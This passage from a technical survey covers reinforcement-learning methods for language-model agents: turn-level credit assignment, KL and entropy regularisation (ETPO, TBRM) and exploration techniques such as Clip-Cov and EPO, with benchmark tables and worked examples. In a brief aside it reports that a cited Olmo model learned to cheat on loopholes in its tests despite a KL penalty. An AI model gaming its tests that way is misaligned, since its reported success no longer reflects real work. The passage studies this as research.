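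The estimate of $Q$ is meant to help the model learn $V$ and is not used to compute the advantage. Removing the estimate lowered success in ALFWorld by 2.4 points with the smaller of two models and by 4.9 points with the larger.

SAPO needs only one attempt per task because the critic supplies the expected return. It used 15% to 36% less peak memory than PPO with a separate critic, and each training step in ALFWorld took about 23% less time.

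### What finer credit gains

The table shows success rates (%) from three papers that used the same two Qwen2.5 models and closely matched settings. Most figures are averages of three runs.

| Method | How it assigns credit | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One advantage per attempt | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | Matching states | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
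| HCAPO | Hindsight | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO | Graph of states | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| PPO | Critic, GAE over tokens | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| PPO | Critic, GAE over turns | 93.0 | 95.8 | 65.6 | 82.3 |
| SAPO | Shared critic, GAE over turns | 94.6 | 96.1 | 66.0 | 83.6 |

Every method that assigns credit to turns beats GRPO in all four columns, by 7 to 22 points. The evidence is strongest for GiGPO, because Feng and colleagues ran it and GRPO themselves with the same settings. Tan, Yang and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO scores from Feng and colleagues' paper, and on three of the four tests their lead over GiGPO is within the variation between runs.

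The two PPO rows differ most. With the smaller model, PPO scored 54.4% in ALFWorld when GAE ran over tokens and 93.0% when it ran over turns. An ALFWorld attempt can have more than 20,000 tokens but at most 50 turns, so GAE passes the final reward back through far fewer predictions when it runs over turns. The two results come from different papers, and other implementation details may also differ. Still, the gap suggests that PPO did poorly in earlier comparisons more because of how it used the critic than because it had one.

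Finer credit isn't always better. POAD's token-level critic beat coarser credit on actions of 5 to 10 tokens, but on ALFWorld's much longer texts, a turn-level critic did better than a token-level one. None of these three papers tested BAD, which might have helped the token-level version.

The methods with a critic have another advantage over GRPO in this comparison. All the methods ran the same number of environments at once, but GRPO made eight attempts at each task, while SAPO made one. SAPO's batches therefore contained eight times as many different tasks, and some of its gain may come from this variety.

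Using a critic was also an advantage with a larger and newer model. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld and got success rates of 83.8% with GRPO, 97.9% with turn-level PPO and 98.7% with SAPO. On WebShop, the scores were 77.2%, 84.8% and 84.4%, in the same order. Success rates on ALFWorld are now too high to separate the best methods, and neither environment resembles a software task with a hundred turns.

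### When a critic is worth its cost

A separate critic takes memory and time. SAPO saves much of both by having the policy and critic share all their weights, but learning to predict values can then damage the agent's behaviour. Liang and colleagues scaled the rewards down before training the value estimates. Without this step, the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 94.6% to 80.5%.

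A critic's predictions are also inaccurate early in training, so it may credit useless turns and blame good ones. GRPO avoids this problem by using a group average instead of a learned prediction. Longer tasks favor a critic, because its predictions improve with training, while a group average cannot distinguish between 100 turns however many attempts it includes.

GiGPO is a sensible first choice for an agent whose environment has states that a program can compare exactly, since it adds almost no computation and reduces to GRPO when no states repeat. For long tasks without repeated states, the evidence favours a critic that estimates value at each turn, if the developer has the resources to train it properly.

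Among the larger agent projects, SWE-Master (Song and colleagues) used a variant of GRPO, while T1 (Yang and colleagues) used PPO with a critic.

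## Entropy-regularised training, token by token

Finer credit assignment directs each update at the tokens that affected the outcome, but it doesn't limit how far training moves the policy from the pretrained model, so an agent may lose variety, fluency or abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Many methods therefore add an entropy or KL-divergence term. "Entropy regularisation" can mean any of three such terms, which have different effects.

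### Three terms that share a name

The simplest form of entropy regularisation adds a small multiple of the policy's current entropy to the training objective at each token position. This entropy bonus spreads out the next-token distribution at that position, but it doesn't include the effect of a token choice on entropy later in the attempt.

An alternative is to count entropy as part of the return, so that credit assignment covers it too:

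$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \beta H_t\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at step $t$ and $\beta$ sets its weight. Suppose the data-science agent can choose between two classifiers that both lead to a score of 0.70. One leaves two equally good ways to finish the program (entropy 0.69) and the other leaves only one (entropy 0). With $\beta = 0.1$ and no discounting, including entropy in the return makes the first classifier worth 0.069 more, while an entropy bonus in the loss leaves the two choices equal in value.

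A KL penalty replaces the entropy with the divergence from a reference model:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})(s_t)\right)$$

This penalty can also go in the loss, as in GRPO, where it acts only on the distribution at each token and ignores later effects.

In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) compared the loss and return versions of the entropy bonus on Atari games. The return version did as well or possibly better, although they had tuned the settings for the loss version.

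The KL penalty and entropy in the return are closely related. If the reference is uniform over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each token has a reference probability of $1/V$, and

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \sum_w \pi(w) \log \frac{\pi(w)}{1/V} = \log V - H(\pi)$$

Penalising this divergence is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, apart from a constant penalty of $\beta \log V$ per token. The constant has no effect if every attempt has the same length. When lengths vary, an entropy bonus rewards the agent for each extra token, while a KL penalty against a uniform reference penalises it. CodeLlama has a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens, so $\log V$ is 10.4. With $\beta = 0.01$, the two versions differ by about 10 over a program of 100 tokens, which is ten times the highest possible ROC AUC.

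Schulman and colleagues saw this effect on Atari, where the entropy version of one method did slightly better than the standard version and the KL version did worse. They suggest the benefit may have come from the constant, since a small positive reward per step encourages longer games.

A pretrained reference model puts nearly all its probability on sensible text, so the penalty keeps the agent near such text, whereas a uniform reference model would push it towards random tokens.

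### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single choice, the policy that balances value against the penalty has an exact formula. Let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$, and define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a')\, e^{Q(a')/\beta}$$

To see that this is the optimum, write out the divergence of any policy $\pi$ from $\pi^*$:

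$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] + \log Z$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The left side is the objective. On the right, $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$.

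Suppose three actions have the following reference probabilities and values:

| Action | Reference | Value | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

With $\beta = 1$, the weight of B is $0.3 \times e^1 = 0.82$ and the others keep their weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 1.52 gives the probabilities in the table. With $\beta = 0.25$, the weight of B is $0.3 \times e^4 = 16.4$, so B gets almost all of the probability. A remains 2.5 times as likely as C in both cases because their values are equal.

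*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a similar problem arises with very unlikely tokens. Suppose SFT has left a probability of 0.001 for the comma before `probability=True` and 0.999 for the bracket. For the optimal policy to choose the comma half the time, the comma's value must exceed the bracket's by $\beta \log 999$, or $6.9\beta$. The comma would have to improve the return by 0.69 with $\beta = 0.1$, and by 0.069 with $\beta = 0.01$.

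RLHF's objective is the one-step case. The whole reply is one action, nothing follows it, and $Q$ is simply the reward model's score. Over several steps, $Q$ must also include future rewards and future penalties:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

$V$ is called a soft value because it lies between the average of $Q$ under the reference and the maximum of $Q$. In the example, the average is 0.3 and the maximum is 1, while $V$ is 0.42 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.71 with $\beta = 0.25$. A soft Bellman update moves the estimates of $Q$ closer to satisfying these equations.

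The difference between one step and many also affects DPO. *From r to Q* (2024) notes that DPO's original derivation needs $Q$ to equal the reward, which is false when each token is a separate step, and rederives DPO for that case. *Follow the Winners* (2026) applies the same kind of tilting to an agent's whole trajectories, raising the probability of those with high returns.

### How ETPO works

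Entropy-regularised token-level policy optimisation (ETPO), from February 2024, applies soft values to each token an agent writes. Wen, Deng and colleagues (2024) give the final version in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. They tested it on the data-science agent.

1. Four networks start as copies of CodeLlama-7B: the policy, a frozen reference model, a Q-network that estimates the value of each token, and a target network, which is a slower-moving copy of the Q-network.
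2. The policy writes programs, the environment runs them, and a buffer stores the states, actions and rewards.
3. For each token in a sample from the buffer, the algorithm computes a target value and trains the Q-network towards it with a squared error.
4. The policy takes one gradient step towards the distribution that the Q-network implies.
5. The target network moves a small step towards the Q-network.

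The target in the third step is the per-token soft Bellman update:

$$Q(s_t, w_t^{1:j}) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi}\left[Q(s_t, w_t^{1:j}, w)\right] - \beta D_{KL}(s_t, w_t^{1:j}) & \text{if } j < n \\ r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi}\left[Q(s_{t+1}, w)\right] - \beta D_{KL}(s_{t+1})\right) & \text{if } j = n \end{cases}$$

Each $D_{KL}$ compares the policy with the reference model on the next token. Within an action, a token's value is the average value of the next token under the policy, minus the KL penalty. The reward and the discount apply only at the action's last token, as in the action decomposition behind POAD.

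Suppose the agent has just written `kernel='rbf'`. A comma, followed by the missing option, leads to 0.70. A bracket leads to a crash and a repair, worth about −0.31. If the policy and the reference both give each token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero and the target for the preceding token is 0.20. If training has raised the comma to 0.9, the average value is 0.60 and the divergence is 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is $0.60 - 0.037 = 0.56$. (These figures ignore penalties later in the program.)

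The target network supplies the $Q$ values on the right-hand side. Without it, every change to the Q-network would immediately change the values it is learning to match, and errors could compound.

Leaving out the discount within an action also keeps the penalty consistent. The divergence for a whole action equals the expected sum of the divergences for its tokens, so the token-level update applies the same total penalty as an update on whole actions. Wen and colleagues prove that the two updates are equivalent.

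The policy step is less well founded. The formula for the optimum makes each token's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)\, e^{Q(w)/\beta}$. The ETPO paper drops $\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)$ as part of a normalising constant and moves the policy towards $e^{Q(w)/\beta}$ alone. But $\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)$ is not a constant, because it differs from token to token. In the three-action example with $\beta = 1$, leaving it out gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 instead of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. The error could be much larger over a full vocabulary, where the reference model rules out thousands of senseless tokens. Starting the Q-network from CodeLlama probably helps, since the Q-values then begin with the model's own preferences.

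The reduction in computation claimed for ETPO applies to the averages in its update. Averaging over every possible next action would require about $10^{1153}$ values, while averaging over the next token requires 32,016, which the network produces in a single pass. The computation therefore grows only linearly with the length of the action. The agent still has to find good programs by sampling, as with POAD.

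### Results on 14 datasets

Wen and colleagues ran each method for 500 interactions on each of 14 datasets and recorded the best ROC AUC it found. "Reflection" means prompting with error messages and no training. PPO-KL is PPO with a KL penalty in the reward and one advantage for the whole action. The last two rows show ETPO with one part changed at a time.

| Method | Average of 14 datasets | Average spread across splits | Pharyngitis | Balance Scale |
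|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reflection | 0.797 | 0.015 | 0.690 | 0.883 |
| CodeLlama-7B, reflection | 0.797 | 0.017 | 0.713 | 0.883 |
| CodeLlama-7B, PPO-KL | 0.801 | 0.016 | 0.713 | 0.883 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ETPO | 0.809 | 0.013 | 0.732 | 0.929 |
| ETPO, discount of 0.99 between tokens | 0.802 | 0.016 | 0.713 | 0.897 |
| ETPO, one action per attempt | 0.804 | 0.017 | 0.736 | 0.902 |

ETPO's average lead over PPO-KL is 0.0085, about half the typical standard deviation across the five random splits of each dataset. All methods used the same splits, so some of that variation cancels out in a comparison. ETPO scored higher than PPO-KL on 13 of the 14 datasets and tied on the other, which is unlikely to be pure chance. But Balance Scale, with only 125 records, accounts for 38% of the average lead. The standard deviation also does not measure how much a second training run on the same split would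 differ from the first.

Each score is the best found during a search, selected on the same validation data used to compute it. An agent whose code usually runs gets more scored programs out of 500 interactions than one whose code often crashes, so it can reach a higher maximum even if its typical working program is no better.

On Balance Scale, the agent started with a random forest that scored 0.746 at the first interaction. By the 16th, it had found logistic regression with rescaled data (0.872), by the 224th a small neural network (0.897), and by the 496th a version of that network with more settings specified (0.929). The agent was prompted for a scikit-learn model but returned a pipeline that also processed the data. Wen and colleagues regard this departure from the prompt as useful exploration.

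ETPO's results look weaker against CAAFE, in which GPT-4 helps a human expert. Each system scores higher on seven of the 14 datasets, but CAAFE has the higher average, at 0.822. On tic-tac-toe, CAAFE scored 0.954 and ETPO scored 0.748.

The training curves are better evidence that the agent improved. They show the average reward of all the programs in each batch, including those that crashed, on four datasets. CodeLlama started far below GPT-4 because much of its code didn't run. PPO-KL improved faster at first, since it gives every token credit at once, but later became unstable. ETPO passes value back one token at a time, so it started slowly, then rose more steadily and finished above both PPO-KL and prompted GPT-4.

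Much of that gain must come from fewer crashes. If working code scores 0.75, each percentage-point rise in the crash rate lowers the average reward by 0.0175, which is twice the margin by which ETPO's best score beats PPO-KL's.

### What the ETPO experiment tested

Wen and colleagues describe PPO-KL as similar to RLHF, but both methods in their experiment learned from the ROC AUC, without human preferences or a reward model. PPO-KL also differs from common RLHF implementations, which give the reward at the last token and spread the KL penalty over all tokens, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The experiment therefore compares ways of assigning credit and does not test the value of human feedback.

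The comparison doesn't test the KL penalty either, because both methods include one. Adding a discount between tokens cut ETPO's lead from 0.0085 to 0.0010, so most of the lead seems to depend on assigning credit correctly to the tokens within an action. With a discount of 0.99 per token, the first token of a 256-token action receives only 8% of the value.

Perplexity was measured before and after ETPO to check whether training had damaged the model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It rose from 2.063 to 2.065 on computer code, from 5.985 to 5.987 on Wikipedia articles, and from 3.577 to 3.579 on scientific papers. All three increases were below 0.1%, but the paper gives no figures for a model trained without the penalty.

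POAD, which has the same lead author, suggests that the penalty may not have been necessary. It uses no soft Q-network and no penalty for diverging from a reference model. After a model was trained with POAD on a household task, its scores on four general language benchmarks stayed the same or rose by up to two points. The POAD paper includes a soft version only in an appendix.

POAD's best programs beat ETPO's on four of the six datasets that both papers used. But POAD had 10,000 interactions to find them, while ETPO had 500, so these results can't show which method is better.

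### Whether to keep the KL penalty

Later work on agents is divided on whether to use a KL penalty. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), which trains a search agent over many turns, includes a reference model for KL regularisation. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which aims to reduce unnecessary tool calls, also includes the penalty in its objective. But *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) gives an objective with clipping and no KL term, and says that many recent algorithms use it.

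The usual argument for dropping the penalty is that an agent has to learn behaviour its reference model rarely shows. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes it so that the model can adapt more freely to a new response format, and reports comparable performance with a simpler training pipeline. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) argues that a strong penalty and tight clipping together kept a model reasoning on its own when it could have used its tools. This explanation doesn't separate the penalty's effect from that of clipping.

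The length of agents' attempts is another reason for caution, because a penalty summed over tokens grows with length. Suppose the divergence averages 0.01 per token and $\beta$ is 0.01. The penalty is 0.01 for a 100-token program, but 10 for an attempt of 100,000 tokens, which would outweigh a reward of 1 for success. GRPO's standard loss avoids this by averaging over the tokens.

A summed penalty also affects some parts of an attempt more than others. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) studies models that write a solution and then decide whether to stop or try again. In its worked example, the KL terms have sizes of 0.47 and 0.33 for the two written solutions, but only 0.04 and 0.02 for the two decisions. If an agent writes a long passage of reasoning before a short command, the penalty would similarly restrict changes to the reasoning much more than changes to the command.

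The main reason to keep the penalty is stability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of long training runs on reasoning tasks, found that the penalty preserved entropy better than other measures and reduced overfitting to misleading rewards. But as training continued, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The remedy was to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

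If training reaches the optimum and the reference is then reset to it, the formula for the optimum multiplies the probabilities by $e^{Q/\beta}$ again in the next round. In the three-action example with $\beta = 1$, a second round gives 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07, the same as a single round with $\beta = 0.5$. With enough resets, the penalty no longer limits how far the policy can move, only how fast.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that lowered $\beta$ to match them in theory. In practice, the schedule beat a fixed $\beta$, but resets did better still. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy close to a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

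Another compromise is to apply the penalty only where the reward provides no training signal. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) penalises only tokens whose advantage is exactly zero, with a coefficient of 0.1, so the probabilities of other tokens can change without penalty. To preserve general abilities, the model also trains on its original version's answers to ordinary prompts, with one such example for every four from RL.

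On easier tasks, the choice may hardly matter. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty from three algorithms that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and performance changed little. Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO without a penalty stayed closer to the base model than SFT did. These experiments don't cover long attempts with tools, where small changes to the policy can add up over many turns.

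The reliability of the reward is probably the best guide to how strongly to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model. In RLHF, there is a strong reason to keep the policy close to the reference, because it can over-optimise the reward model. A sound test suite remains valid however far the policy moves. If the tests have loopholes, the penalty is a poor substitute for fixing them, since Golechha and colleagues' Olmo model learned to cheat despite a penalty.

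*AEM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures entropy over whole responses rather than individual tokens, because the environment reacts only to a complete response.

### Whether soft Q-methods grew beyond ETPO

A soft Q-method learns values and derives the policy from them, while PPO and GRPO adjust the policy directly. The two approaches are closer than they look. Schulman and colleagues proved that if $Q$ is written as $V + \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and the data come from the current policy, the gradient of the soft Q-learning error has two parts. One is a policy gradient for the return with the KL penalty, and the other trains the value estimate. PPO with a critic and a KL penalty in the reward does roughly the same work. (ETPO falls outside the exact result because its policy and Q-values are in separate networks.)

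Several later methods use this connection to avoid a separate Q-network. *ShiQ* (2025) treats the language model's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities) as Q-values. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) defines soft values for each partial response, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies token-level values to RLHF.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, still described value-based methods for language-model reasoning as largely unexplored. They suspect that developers avoided these methods because repeatedly updating values from other estimated values is less stable than optimising a policy. Their own method, TBRM, replaces the chain of token updates with one equation for the whole attempt. It minimises the square of

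$$V_\theta(s_1) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} - \frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}$$

where $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of the token probabilities in attempt $\tau$, and $V_\theta(s_1)$ is a value computed from the model's logits at the first token. Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.5$, the value is 1.2 and the log-ratio is 0.3. The expression equals $1.2 + 0.3 - 2 = -0.5$, so training raises the value estimate and the probability of the attempt. The method also keeps the reference probability that ETPO's policy step leaves out.

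Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy (%) over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Attempts per problem | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With equal numbers of attempts, TBRM is ahead by about one point. Its advantage in memory and speed is clearer. With one attempt per problem, it used a third less memory than PPO, and each training step was 3.1 times as fast as a GRPO step with four attempts.

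These results come from single responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The largest model has seven billion parameters, the same as ETPO's. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) continues the work on TBRM, again on a reasoning task without an environment.

Extending the method to agents raises a further problem because Yuan and colleagues assume that each token fully determines the next state. This is true when a model writes alone, but a search engine may return different results for the same query. The squared error then includes random variation in the results as well as errors in the value estimates, and an unbiased gradient requires two independent results for the same action. Collecting them means restoring the environment to its earlier state, the same resource-intensive operation that makes exact credit for each turn impractical.

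## Keeping the agent exploring

RL can only reinforce what the agent sometimes tries, and an agent with high token entropy may still do the same thing in every attempt.

Long tasks make this worse because success takes several right choices in a row. Suppose a household task depends on five choices, such as which drawer to open, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.3. It then succeeds in 0.24% of attempts, and only 2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. At 0.5 per choice, 22% of groups would contain one. Early choices also limit later ones, so varying its later actions won't help an agent that never opens the right drawer.

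### Varied words, actions and states

Token entropy measures how much the agent's next token can vary. Action diversity is the number of different actions the agent takes in the same situation, and coverage is the number of different states it reaches.

An agent's text can vary without its actions varying. Suppose the data-science agent starts its program with one of five equally likely comments and then always writes the same code. The choice of comment adds $\log 5 = 1.61$ to the entropy of its text, but every program does the same thing. An agent can also try many different actions without learning more about its environment. In ALFWorld, every command that cannot be carried out returns the same message, "Nothing happens", so trying ten different impossible commands reveals no more than trying one.

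### What prompted models do in simple games

A bandit problem tests exploration almost in isolation. The agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each of which pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. Suppose one button pays 60% of the time and another 40%. After one press of each, there is a 16% chance that only the worse button has paid. A greedy agent, which always picks the button with the best average so far, would then never press the better one again.

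*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems without further training. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of how each button had performed. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 2 models settled on a good-looking option too early, even when their reasoning had identified a better one. RL fine-tuning made the models explore more and act on their reasoning more often.

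Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But RL does not reliably stop repetition. Dupty and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld with GiGPO, the method that compares actions taken from matching states. The agent solved 89% of its test tasks, but in its failed attempts, 72% of its steps produced an observation it had already seen.

### How reward ends exploration

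Suppose the data-science agent uses a support vector classifier in 95% of attempts and a neural network in 5%. The neural networks would score higher with more practice, but they crash more often because the agent has rarely used them. Training therefore makes them rarer, and the agent abandons them before it has learned to use them. When neural networks make up 5% of attempts, about a third of groups of eight attempts include one. That share falls to 8% of groups when they make up 1% of attempts, and to less than 1% of groups when they make up 0.1%.

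*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows that, for a softmax policy, the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. So when entropy is close to zero, learning almost stops, even if the policy is bad.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how performance changes as entropy falls. They trained 11 open models from four families with three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. Within the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall by 73% and the models make 76% of their eventual gain. The following curve fitted the runs well:

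$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is performance on validation problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Performance reaches its maximum, $b - a$, when entropy falls to zero. With invented values of $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.70$, a model scores 0.43 at a starting entropy of 0.6, 0.50 when entropy has fallen to 0.3, and at most 0.55.

The reason entropy falls lies in which tokens training reinforces. For a small update,

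$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{w \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(w),\ \Delta z(w)\big)$$

where $\Delta z(w)$ is the change in the logit of token $w$. This follows from the derivative of entropy with respect to a logit, which is $-\pi(w)(\log \pi(w) + H)$. Entropy falls when training raises tokens that were already likely, and rises when it raises unlikely ones.

Suppose the agent gives a bracket a probability of 0.9 and a comma 0.1. An update that raises the bracket's logit by 0.1 and lowers the comma's by 0.1 reduces entropy by about 0.04, and the opposite update increases it by about the same amount. A pretrained model's likely tokens are usually good ones, so the covariance tends to be positive. Cui and colleagues found that it stayed positive throughout training, which explains the steady decline in entropy.

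The fitted curve describes training without intervention, so it does not determine what a model can achieve. According to *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, changes in entropy have no direct connection to performance. By selecting which advantages contribute to the update, an algorithm can keep entropy steady while reward rises.

### Clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

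PPO's clipping slows the discovery of rare tokens. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 on one batch. If every batch pushed it to the limit, it would take about 34 batches to reach 0.5. A token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clip-higher raises the upper limit, for example to 1.28, and keeps the lower limit unchanged. The rare token would then need about 25 batches to reach 0.5.

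*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects this to the covariance account. It proves, for a simplified case, that the clipped tokens are less likely than average. Clipping at the top stops these unlikely tokens from becoming more probable, which would have raised entropy, while clipping at the bottom stops them from becoming less probable, which would have lowered it.

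Clip-Cov and KL-Cov use the covariance directly. Each token's contribution is

$$c_i = \left(\log \pi(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi}\right)\left(A_i - \bar{A}\right)$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. Clip-Cov picks a few tokens with high contributions and removes them from the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the original settings: a share of 0.0002 of all tokens, with contributions between 1 and 5. In a batch of a million tokens, Clip-Cov would drop only 200. KL-Cov ranks the tokens by the same measure and applies a KL penalty to those at the top.

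Suppose a batch has an average log-probability of −0.3 and an average advantage of zero. A token with a probability of 0.99 and an advantage of +1.5 contributes 0.43, too little for Clip-Cov to act. A token with a probability of 0.1 and an advantage of −1 contributes 2.0, which is enough. Clip-Cov would act on a likely token in this batch only if its advantage were above 3.3, so the method mostly protects unlikely tokens that appeared in bad attempts.

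Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives their average scores (%).

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the baseline's after the latter had levelled off. The larger model gained more, perhaps because it had more good alternatives to find.

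A later comparison, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), is less encouraging. The ranking of the methods changed with model size and how they were scored, and it did not match their ranking by entropy. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy with a three-billion-parameter model, but with a seven-billion-parameter model its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

Those tests used single responses to mathematics problems. For agents, Verma reports that Clip-Cov worked on a search task after other attempts to control entropy had failed. Entropy settled into a band, drifting down from about 0.73 to 0.64, while accuracy on simple questions improved. An ordinary entropy bonus is less effective, since *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* found that it gave small gains or none in language-model RL.

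### Holding entropy within its historical range

Entropy in multi-turn training can swing up and down instead of falling steadily. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this on tasks of 30 or more turns with a reward only at the end. A constant entropy bonus did better than one that was larger in early turns, where the agent should explore, and smaller in later ones. The same weights produce every turn, so a change intended for one turn affects the others.

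EPO instead adds a bonus for entropy and a penalty for leaving a range around the historical average:

$$P = \left[\kappa_l \bar{H} - H\right]_+ + \left[H - \kappa_r \bar{H}\right]_+$$

Here $H$ is the entropy at one token and $\bar{H}$ is the average over all earlier training steps. Negative values in the brackets count as zero, and $\kappa_l$ and $\kappa_r$ set the range. Suppose the average is 0.8 and the range is 0.5 to 1.5 times the average, or 0.4 to 1.2. A token with an entropy of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.3, and one with an entropy of 2.0 gets a penalty of 0.8. The weight on the penalty starts high and declines during training.

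Because the average includes all of training, it moves slowly and dampens sudden swings but allows a gradual decline. In one successful run, entropy fell from 1.2 to 0.3. The formula treats all tokens alike, so it also penalises certainty where certainty is correct, such as in the second half of a word.

The table shows success rates (%) after convergence, averaged over three runs, on task variants seen in training. ScienceWorld is a text environment for simple scientific experiments.

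| Environment and model | Base method | Alone | With EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, 7B | PPO | 38.4 | 96.8 |
| ScienceWorld, 7B | GRPO | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | PPO | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | GRPO | 63.3 | 75.8 |

The improvement of "up to 152%" in the abstract is the relative gain in the first row. The baseline for that gain was a PPO run that had failed, and GRPO without EPO scored more than twice as high as that run. In ALFWorld, the average of each PPO run's best score fell from 95.8% to 85.4% when EPO was added. The evidence that the range matters is better. On ScienceWorld, PPO with the entropy bonus but without the range levelled off at 50% to 60%, while full EPO reached 80% to 100%.

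### Branching where the agent is uncertain

Trainers can also concentrate rollouts where a different choice is most likely to matter. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool returns a result. The rise is larger after a web search than after running Python, probably because search results are long and varied while program output is often a single number. Their method, ARPO, starts new branches at these points.

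1. The agent makes several complete attempts at a task, and the trainer holds back part of the rollout budget for branches.
2. The algorithm records the entropy of the first few tokens of each attempt.
3. After each tool call, it measures entropy again over the same number of tokens and computes the change, $\Delta H_t$.
4. It computes $P_t = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta H_t$. If $P_t$ exceeds a threshold, the agent continues from that point in several different ways.
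5. If budget remains when all the attempts have ended, the agent uses it for new complete attempts.

With invented settings of $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.6, a normalised rise of 0.8 gives $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.7$ and triggers a branch, while a rise of 0.2 gives $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ and does not.

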